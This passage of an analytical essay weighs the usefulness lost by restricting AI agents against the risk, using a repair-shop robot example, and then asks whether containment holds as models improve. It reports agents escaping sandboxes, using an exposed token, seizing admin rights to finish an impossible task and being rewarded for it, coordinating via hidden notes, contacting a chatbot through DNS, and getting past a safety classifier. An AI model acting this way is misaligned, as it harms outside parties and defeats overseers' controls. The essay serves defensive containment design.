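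It also helps to test a substitute for the removed channel. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by querying databases. One of its tools translated requests into database code and was also the agent's only way to see the real names of tables and columns. On one set of tasks, removing this tool from Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its success rate by 6.6 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

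The researchers then gave the agent a read-only lookup that only returned the names. The agent scored 24.9 points higher with the lookup than with no tool, and 18.3 points higher than with the translator. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings, significantly in six. The agent needed the names, but the translator's other functions hurt its performance. A builder who finds that the bench robot does better with a web connection should likewise test it with the same pages stored on a disk before concluding that it needs the connection.

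### Which tasks lose most

Many computer tasks don't need the live internet. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers examined 369 desktop tasks and agreed that 67 of them, or 18%, required a live public service. *SQBench* (2026), a test of office-style workflows, turns the network off for 196 tasks and on for only the 24 that need retrieval or up-to-date information. The share of tasks that need the internet is probably higher in ordinary work, because test designers often prefer information that doesn't change, which makes scoring more reliable.

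When a task depends on current information, a system with narrow web access may do nearly as well as one with broad access. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. It scored 77.4% with web search alone, 78.4% with a full browser and 79.0% with an open network connection but no browser. Cutting the time limit in the last setting from 3,000 seconds to 900 lowered the score to 73.5%, a bigger drop than any change in access caused. With only 25 tasks, differences of a point or two mean little. Every setting kept some access to the web, and removing it entirely would presumably have made many of the tasks impossible.

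The restrictions reduce performance less on knowledge questions, at least for strong models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of results on a test of 2,500 very hard questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web access and code execution, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from web access.

Weaker models have more to lose from these restrictions. *AgentHop* (2026) compared 19 models on questions that require following citations between scientific papers. Among models that gave valid answers without tools, those with the lowest scores generally gained the most from tools. Three models did worse with tools, because the extra steps disrupted answers they could have given directly. The bench robot's on-board model will be weaker than the best online ones, so its builder can't assume it will lose as little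 as a leading model does.

Turning off the network does little harm to software repair, because the code and its tests are already on the machine. In Liu and Han's offline runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 422 of 447 tasks. Their earlier runs allowed web access, and in 71% of those with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs. A builder who used such runs to estimate the value of web access would largely be measuring copying, which helps only when a fix has already been published.

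Losing a local tool can reduce an agent's performance far more than losing web access. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 builds engineering models in Simulink, a program that simulates physical systems. The researchers chose ten tasks on which the agent did well, then stopped it from running simulations to check its work. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88. Choosing high-scoring tasks exaggerates the fall somewhat, since some of those scores were probably lucky, but the agent scored lower on all ten.

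Code tools also matter for document work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that scores on 100 prompts about real PDF files were 72.7% with Anthropic's internal harness and 87.6% with tools for running Python code. Without a code interpreter, the bench robot probably loses some ability to analyse measurements, which its fixed functions need to make up for.

The *SimuVerity* result suggests that, of the shop's restrictions, leaving the power-on test of phones to a technician may reduce the robot's usefulness the most, because the robot then can't check whether its repair worked. The technician can restore most of that feedback by entering the test results on the keypad, including what failed and any voltages measured, instead of just handing the phone back.

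### What least privilege costs

AgentDojo, a widely used test, gives an agent tasks in a simulated bank, office or chat system and subjects it to prompt injection. It measures both how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks fail.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) ran agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of its security in certain configurations. The kernel let each agent call only the functions its task needed. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared AgentDojo's tool filter, which narrows the set of tools before the agent starts work, with a gate that checks details such as the recipient of a payment. *SPA* (2026) took an agent that had to plan its actions in advance and added rules to prevent text from untrusted sources from supplying the details of sensitive actions.

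| Restriction | Tasks completed, before → after | Successful attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the functions needed (Alhindi) | 68% → 58% | 48% → 7% |
| Tool filter (*The Same Zero*) | 86.6% → 25.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| Gate on details (*The Same Zero*) | 86.6% → 79.7% | 4.3% → 0.5% |
| Rules on untrusted text (*SPA*) | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

The models and tasks differ between studies, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. *The Same Zero* did test the gate and the filter on the same tasks, and removing the last half a percentage point of attacks reduced completed work by more than 50 points. *SPA* eliminated four successful attacks in 949 attempts, but completed work fell by 24 points. Its rules rejected about half of all plans, typically because a detail of a planned action came from something the agent had read. An agent that pays bills has to use such details,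 since it reads the amount from the bill.

Alhindi's result is the most encouraging for the bench robot, which also has a fixed list of functions, but it is a best case because the granted functions came from AgentDojo's own solution to each task. A builder who doesn't know the tasks in advance would have to grant more. The drop from 68% to 58% wasn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size.

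Some of the loss may be avoidable. Alhindi's agents received descriptions of every function, including those they couldn't use, and some tasks failed when the model called one that the kernel blocked. The bench robot's harness should describe only the functions available for the current job.

### When a restriction adds usefulness

A firm boundary can save people from approving every step. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that constant permission requests slow the work down and lead users to pay less attention to what they approve. In October 2025, the company added a sandbox in which the agent can work without asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

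That figure measures interruptions rather than hours saved, and it comes from the company that makes the product. The reasoning still applies to the bench robot, because the separate controller limits the arms' speed and force, so a technician doesn't have to approve each movement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company makes the same case for fixed limits across its products and admits that some of its earlier boundaries failed and needed changes.

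Restrictions can also help an agent complete its tasks when it is attacked. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a defence that holds agents to a set of rules and isolates injected instructions. Under attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64.2% of its tasks with the defence and 52.8% without it. When nobody attacked, it completed 73.4% with the defence and 78.3% without. Based on these figures, the defence would increase the total number of tasks completed only if attackers targeted more than about 30% of them. Few repair shops are attacked that often, so the main justification for the bench robot's restrictions has to be that they prevent harm.

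A better design may further reduce the loss of usefulness. *Twin Agent* (2026) separates an agent's privileges and reports that the agent suffered almost no successful attacks and completed slightly more tasks than an unrestricted one. The paper suggests this may be because the model had less clutter to read.

### Impossible tasks

Some of the lost usefulness can return as risk, because a model that can't finish its task may start testing its limits.

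OpenAI's unsanctioned message board began on 12 May 2026, when an agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one and began writing their own.

Many of the tasks in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

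Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the effect of impossibility is difficult to separate from the effect of time. Both effects support keeping impossible tasks away from the system and limiting how long it works on any one task.

Training can make the problem worse by rewarding the workaround. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a post on a simulated social media site a particular "updated" time, although the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model responsible for most of the break-in.

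Granting live access doesn't entirely remove the pressure to get around restrictions, because some tasks are impossible with any permitted level of access. On 13 May, an agent with web access searched for the same protein file. When public searches failed, it tried again using a Hugging Face user's exposed access token.

The technician's check before each job should therefore catch repairs that need an outside server, such as fitting a phone with a new screen that won't work until the manufacturer approves it. For other jobs, the controller can lock the arms after a fixed time, perhaps 90 minutes, and call a staff member. This will sometimes interrupt a nearly finished repair.

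### Recovering part of the loss

Stored copies work best for information that changes slowly. Huang and colleagues rescored the same set of agents' answers over time against the live web pages they cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, as prices, availability and other details changed. Stored web pages would go out of date in a similar way. The circuit diagram of a 1998 radio won't change, so the bench robot can keep diagrams on disk for years and leave prices and stock levels to the shop's own computer.

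A library may add little if the model already knows what is in it. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested models on translating advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5 completed 204 of 341 tasks with the relevant textbook and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 136 with it and 133 without it. Both models consulted the textbook in more than 93% of the runs where they had it, so frequent use of a source doesn't show that it helps.

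In Khoeurn and colleagues' database study, Gemini could often guess the real column names from the business terms it was given. But when the researchers replaced those names with meaningless codes, its success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. Similarly, the bench robot may manage a common radio from general knowledge, but not a board full of chips with the manufacturer's private part numbers. The shop should therefore add material on unusual devices to its library first.

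A simulated service can replace an outside one for testing. A small computer that imitates an internet provider would let a technician confirm that a repaired router connects, without joining it to a real network. A simulation can't supply anything that only the real service has, such as a manufacturer's approval code. A missing function can also make a task impossible, as in OpenAI's simulated social media site, so someone should try each job on the simulation first.

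For everything else, a person can fetch what the robot needs. If 15 jobs in 100 need a missing manual and each search takes six minutes, staff spend 90 minutes searching per 100 jobs. The robot can start on another device while it waits. Huang and colleagues found only a small difference between web search and a full browser, which suggests that the robot would lose little by receiving selected pages instead of browsing for itself. But this depends on someone being available, and staff in a busy shop may be tempted to let the robot do its own searching.

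### A hundred repair jobs

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop sends 100 jobs to the bench robot under three settings: no network or library, stored manuals with a person who finds missing ones, and live web access. Each completed job is worth $50 to the shop, and each staff minute costs $1. A serious incident is one that harms people or systems outside the shop.

| | No network | Stored manuals | Live web |
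|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 60 | 78 | 84 |
| Staff minutes | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Value before harm | $2,500 | $3,300 | $3,700 |
| Chance of a serious incident | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm at $100,000 an incident | $1 | $2 | $100 |
| Value after harm | $2,499 | $3,298 | **$3,600** |
| Expected harm at $1 million an incident | $10 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Value after harm | $2,490 | **$3,280** | $2,700 |
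| Expected harm at $100 million an incident | $1,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Value after harm | **$1,500** | $1,300 | −$96,300 |

Live web access is best if an incident costs less than about $408,000. At that point, its extra $400 of value over stored manuals equals its extra expected harm. Stored manuals are best if an incident costs between that and $80 million, and having no library is best above $80 million.

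The thresholds depend heavily on the chance of an incident, which is the hardest number to estimate. If live access were ten times safer than the table assumes, it would remain the best choice for harms up to $5 million. The case for having no library is especially sensitive to these estimates. It depends on manuals being slightly risky to bring in, and leaves out any risk from the 40 jobs the robot can't finish without them. If being unable to finish those jobs led the robot to probe its limits, doubling the risk to 2 in 100,000, stored manuals would be better than no library at every level of harm.

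### The pressure to connect anyway

A shop owner might reasonably look at the same table and choose live access. At 5,000 jobs a year, it brings in $20,000 more than stored manuals. On the invented figures, a serious incident would occur about once in 20 years, so the owner would probably earn the extra income for years before one happened.

The owner may not pay for most of the harm, either. The OpenAI agents' break-in damaged Hugging Face, which had no part in deciding to run the test. If the shop paid only 5% of the cost of an incident, live access would be its most profitable choice until the total harm reached about $8.2 million. For any incident costing between $408,000 and $8.2 million, connecting the robot would benefit the shop but cause a net loss overall.

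Manufacturers also benefit from connecting a robot, because it can then use a stronger online model, receive updates without a technician's visit and send back data for training the next version. Competition makes even small gains valuable. Liu and Han cite a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point improvement over a rival programming harness, though many of the differences they saw between identical runs were larger. A robot maker could easily advertise the six extra jobs in the example, but the incidents that an air gap prevents wouldn't appear in any sales figures.

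Customers want both freedom and safety. The security engineer akingscote writes that people hope a sandboxed agent will do roughly what they would do themselves, only faster and more securely. Even a company with a large security staff has to compromise. OpenAI says the controls on its research sandboxes balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Anthropic later cut live web access from its internal evaluations, accepting the loss of usefulness, but it did so after its models had overstepped.

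If whoever causes an incident had to pay for it, the shop's choice would be closer to the best one overall, although a small shop couldn't pay for a very large loss. Compulsory insurance could cover more of such a loss, and an insurer could charge less for a robot with an air gap. Within the shop, anyone who wants a connection should first show, in a paired test, that stored manuals can't do the job. Any connection the shop approves should have an end date, because staff will find it much harder to give up once they rely on it.

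## Whether containment holds as systems grow more capable

Even if the shop never connects the robot to a network, updates will keep replacing its model, and a barrier that contained the first model may not contain a more capable successor. Several writers argue that containment must eventually fail as models improve. Their arguments rest on different premises, some much stronger than others.

### A cleverer system finds flaws its builders missed

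All large software contains mistakes, and a system better than its builders at finding them will presumably find some they missed. Recent evidence supports this, at least for ordinary software. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a simulated display gave the model more code to attack.

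The bench robot's builder should therefore expect less from the virtual machine around the robot's models. The virtual machine still protects the logs from accidental damage by a model, but if a model tries to escape, the builder has to rely on the separate controller and the absence of radios.

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that a downloadable model from 2025, given a suitable harness, could have escaped in much the same way as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), gives this some support, reporting that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it didn't patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But the agents had first got online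 through flaws that nobody knew about, so poor maintenance can't be the whole explanation.

Removing or simplifying a robot's components leaves even a very capable model fewer flaws to exploit. A robot with no Wi-Fi chip has no Wi-Fi software to attack, and a controller with a few hundred lines of code has few places where a mistake could go unnoticed. Engineers could even prove mathematically that the controller rejects every command above the speed limit. The proof would hold for any model because it concerns only the controller, but it wouldn't cover a worn brake or a technician who opens the case.

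*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is more sceptical of physical barriers and disputes a suggestion by the research organisation RAND that existing safeguards might keep out even an "arbitrarily intelligent" AI agent. It objects that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap, and that an AI system could manipulate people into defeating shielding or encryption. It adds that limiting bandwidth may not help if the system needs very little.

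These are good reasons not to rely on one measure, but the examples mostly show that people are the weak point. Stuxnet is thought to have crossed the air gap on removable drives that people carried, and someone has to open the door of a shielded room. Since a more capable model may also be more persuasive, the shop's rules for staff need as much attention as its hardware.

### Any output worth having can influence people

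In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that a "leakproof" system, one that lets no information out, would be pointless, because people have to observe a system to benefit from it, and what they observe can change what they do. He also recommended restricting the information that goes in, since a system that knows nothing about people would find them harder to manipulate. The bench robot can't meet that condition because it has to listen to customers.

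*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* makes the same point with a computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete, which is safe but useless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this safety disappears once the system affects the world enough to be worth having. This can happen without the system tricking anyone, as in their example of Alice.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that useful output always influences someone. But the output is dangerous only if that influence is enough to cause serious harm and people can't check the output before acting on it. How well they can check depends on the task. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whoever wrote it. A technician can test a repaired radio by switching it on. A new drug needs years of trials, and some side effects may appear only later. Their argument is strongest for inventions like the drug,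 which are also what they expect people to want from a superintelligence.

Even with a radio, checking that it works is easier than checking that the robot did nothing else to it. A bad solder joint might pass today's test and overheat next year. Comparing the circuit board with a photograph of an identical one would reveal an extra part but perhaps not a weak joint.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a developer that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless developer. This is a serious objection to containment as a plan for the whole world, but it doesn't show that any particular containment setup will fail.

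### What the undecidability proof rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof that no procedure can take any program and any input, always finish, and correctly determine whether running the program on that input would harm people.

No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do something harmful. An opponent could write a program that runs a harmless calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. To judge this program, the checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every possible calculation.

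The proof shows that no filter can classify every possible program correctly. A filter could still block every harmful program if it also rejected some harmless ones. For example, it could accept only programs simple enough to analyse completely, but it would then reject many useful ones.

The proof also doesn't apply to programs with a time limit. If the controller stops every program after 90 minutes, every program is certain to halt. Someone could in principle run a copy for 90 minutes on every possible input and see what it did, but there would be far too many inputs to test. The builder therefore needs a channel narrow enough to check some other way.

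The bench robot's controller only has to check each command as it arrives, not predict what the model will do. With 240 possible commands, a job of 50 commands could go in about 10¹¹⁹ different ways, too many to test. But suppose the controller keeps a short record of the current voltage, the position of the iron and a few other facts, with 1,000 possible states in all. There are then only 240,000 combinations of state and command, and a computer can check them all quickly. If every permitted command leads from one safe state to another, no sequence of commands can reach an unsafe state, however long the sequence or capable the model.

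This guarantee holds only if the record matches what is on the bench, and it covers only the dangers that the builder wrote into the definition of a safe state. It can't cover a minute of unrestricted speech, because the controller would need to know what each customer might do after hearing it.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. He reports general agreement that limits on what a superintelligence can do are temporary at best. But he analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves the easier ones for later work. He accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and the bench robot is somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

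Yampolskiy also argues that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake. That may be true of a superintelligence, but a shop still benefits from halving its chance of a fire.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". The first is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and the second is "I can't see any way to do that." Alfonseca and colleagues proved that a perfect checker is impossible in the first sense. The claim that a superintelligence would get out of any useful box is closer to the second. It may well be correct, but it is a judgement about designs and minds that nobody has yet seen.

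### How much extra layers help

The first argument for containment is that it doesn't depend on the system's aims. A machine built without a radio lacks one whether the model is honest, confused or hostile. Using several layers of containment can also make escape much less likely but, as with the two firewalls, only if the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose three containment layers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If one shared flaw causes every failure, all three fail together 1% of the time, so the two extra layers add no protection.

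| Cause of the failures | Chance that all three layers fail together |
|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth come from a shared flaw | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All come from a shared flaw | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of adding another layer. When a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, adding a fourth layer with the same flaw leaves the risk at about one in 1,000. The builder would do better to find and remove the shared flaw.

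Layers can also multiply the work of getting out, provided the system loses its progress when it fails. Suppose each of the three layers lets through one attempt in 100. A system that has to start again after every failure would need about a million attempts on average, while one that keeps its place after beating a layer would need about 300, or 100 per layer.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents coordinating over the summer to obtain resources and internet access. OpenAI's agents kept some of their progress by leaving each other notes. To prevent this, the bench robot's builder can clear the robot's saved memory after each job and restore its virtual machine from a clean copy. The robot would then forget anything it had learned about the barrier, but also any tricks for repairing that model of radio.

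An alarm makes it difficult for a system to make even 300 attempts undetected. If the alarm has only a 2% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that it misses all 300 is about 0.2%. As with the layers, this assumes that the misses are independent, but a system that finds out what the alarm can't detect could make every attempt that way.

### Buying time

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collects more than 50 containment measures and arranges them in four levels, like the defences of a nuclear power plant:

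1. A design that fails safely.
2. Limits on the system's abilities, with automatic cut-offs if it turns against its operators.
3. Isolation from the outside world.
4. Ways to stop a system that has already escaped.

Turchin thinks that operators may have a brief chance, which could be as short as a millisecond, to catch a system turning against them, because the system has to think about hiding its thoughts before it can hide them. If it built a model of itself to improve, it would also more than double its use of computing power, which a meter could detect. These signs are useful only if the system's thoughts are readable and something reacts in time.

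The Berkman Klein Center (2025) also compares the Guillotine hypervisor to the containment structures of nuclear plants. The comparison helps with planning layers of containment, but it can make their combined strength look greater than it is, because a capable model might search for the weakest point, which steam in a reactor building doesn't do.

Turchin thinks that many independent measures would have a fairly good chance of containing a human-level system but might not contain a superintelligent one, and that confinement will eventually fail. He therefore recommends using very capable systems as little as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of passing without one. At the same rate, a repair robot that did 5,000 jobs a year would have only about a 61% chance of completing its first year without a catastrophic error.

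He suggests asking the powerful system to write a simpler program to do the repeated work. This would suit the bench robot, whose manufacturer could have a strong model in a tightly sealed laboratory write a new test for faulty chargers. People would check the code, and robots with weaker models could then run it thousands of times.

Babcock and colleagues also saw containment as a way to gain time, in their case for testing a system until developers could make it safer. The time is valuable only if someone does that testing. A manufacturer that seals a model in a robot and never studies its behaviour will know no more about the model's aims after five years than at the start.

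Clymer and colleagues rated isolation as practical but gave it a low score for scalability, which measures how well an argument applies to very powerful systems. The score is low because isolation makes a system less useful, not because they predict that isolated systems will escape. None of the 16 arguments they rated got full marks for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" predicts that developers will change how they argue for a system's safety as AI improves. They would begin by showing that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and later that controls prevent it from causing one. For stronger systems they would need evidence that the system is trustworthy, and eventually they might have to rely on AI advisers whose judgement they had good reason to trust.

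A repair shop can put off much of this change because old radios don't get harder to fix. The shop can keep a model that does the job and refuse upgrades that add nothing useful. But AI systems outside the shop could still improve, and an attacker could use one to design a more effective sticker for the robot to read.

### Green's question about sandboxes

In a post quoted by Willison, Green points out that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for each other on the package server changed what the recipients did. He considers this enough for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. A message would take over an agent, which would then pass the message on. AI personal assistants could spread such messages through email, Slack and shared documents.

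According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although nobody had yet seen this outside a test. He also says OpenAI had just paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent reaching an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. Software needs DNS so often that a builder may not think of it as a communication channel.

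Green's worm is a strong argument against assuming that giving each agent its own sandbox contains the group. Whether the group is contained depends on everything the sandboxes share.

Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports similar views from the security industry. Agents can take unintended actions through tools they are allowed to use, without escaping containment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for contained systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, told Sabin that an on-off switch can't solve the problem. His team is developing finer access controls and separate AI systems to monitor the agents.

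The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. A sandbox controls only what the agent can reach, so CoSAI recommends permissions for each action and a rule that an agent handing work to another can never pass on more authority than it has itself.

Others consider the sandbox itself more important. Willison agrees with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Rehberger had tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions. He reported an attack that got malicious code past it 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

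These positions are mostly compatible. Rehberger's result is a good reason to have a fixed barrier outside the AI, and Green's example shows that such a barrier does little about messages sent through permitted channels.

The bench robot's permitted channels are so slow that a worm would probably die out. In an invented example, a hijacked robot hides a note in 100 devices before staff notice. One device in 200 later reaches another bench robot, and half of the notes that arrive hijack the robot that reads them. Each hijacked robot would then hijack 0.25 others on average, and the outbreak would end after an average of about 1.3 robots, including the first. A hijacked email assistant that wrote to 50 other assistants, and succeeded with half of them, would hijack 25, and those could hijack 625 more.

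### When models stop testing the barrier

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 did. Some of that improvement may come from the models recognising the test, and it reflects their choices rather than their capabilities.

Developers tend to give better-behaved models more access, so better behaviour does not necessarily make containment less necessary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. The company reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage keeps growing. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

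Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the one before it, but has access to systems where each failure does 20 times as much harm. The expected harm would double.

Good behaviour also leaves the barrier less tested. Suppose a sandbox has a hole that a model has a 1% chance of finding each time it tries to get out. Over 1,000 runs, a model that tries in 40% of them makes 400 attempts and has a 98% chance of finding the hole, while a model that tries in 4% makes 40 attempts and has a 33% chance. Staff are therefore more likely to believe the barrier is sound when they run the better-behaved model, but the hole would still be there if an update, a jailbreak or an unusual task made that model try harder.

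A shop with a better-behaved model can reasonably relax the restrictions that protect only against minor mistakes, for example by asking staff to confirm fewer measurements. It should keep the air gap and the controller's limits, which protect against the rare case when the model behaves badly.

A model that breaks rules tests the barrier by accident. Once models behave well, the manufacturer has to test it deliberately. It can order each new model to attack the barrier, and it can also use an older model that readily breaks rules without being told to. The new model is more likely to have the skill to find a well-hidden hole, but the older one may try things that nobody thought to put in the instructions.
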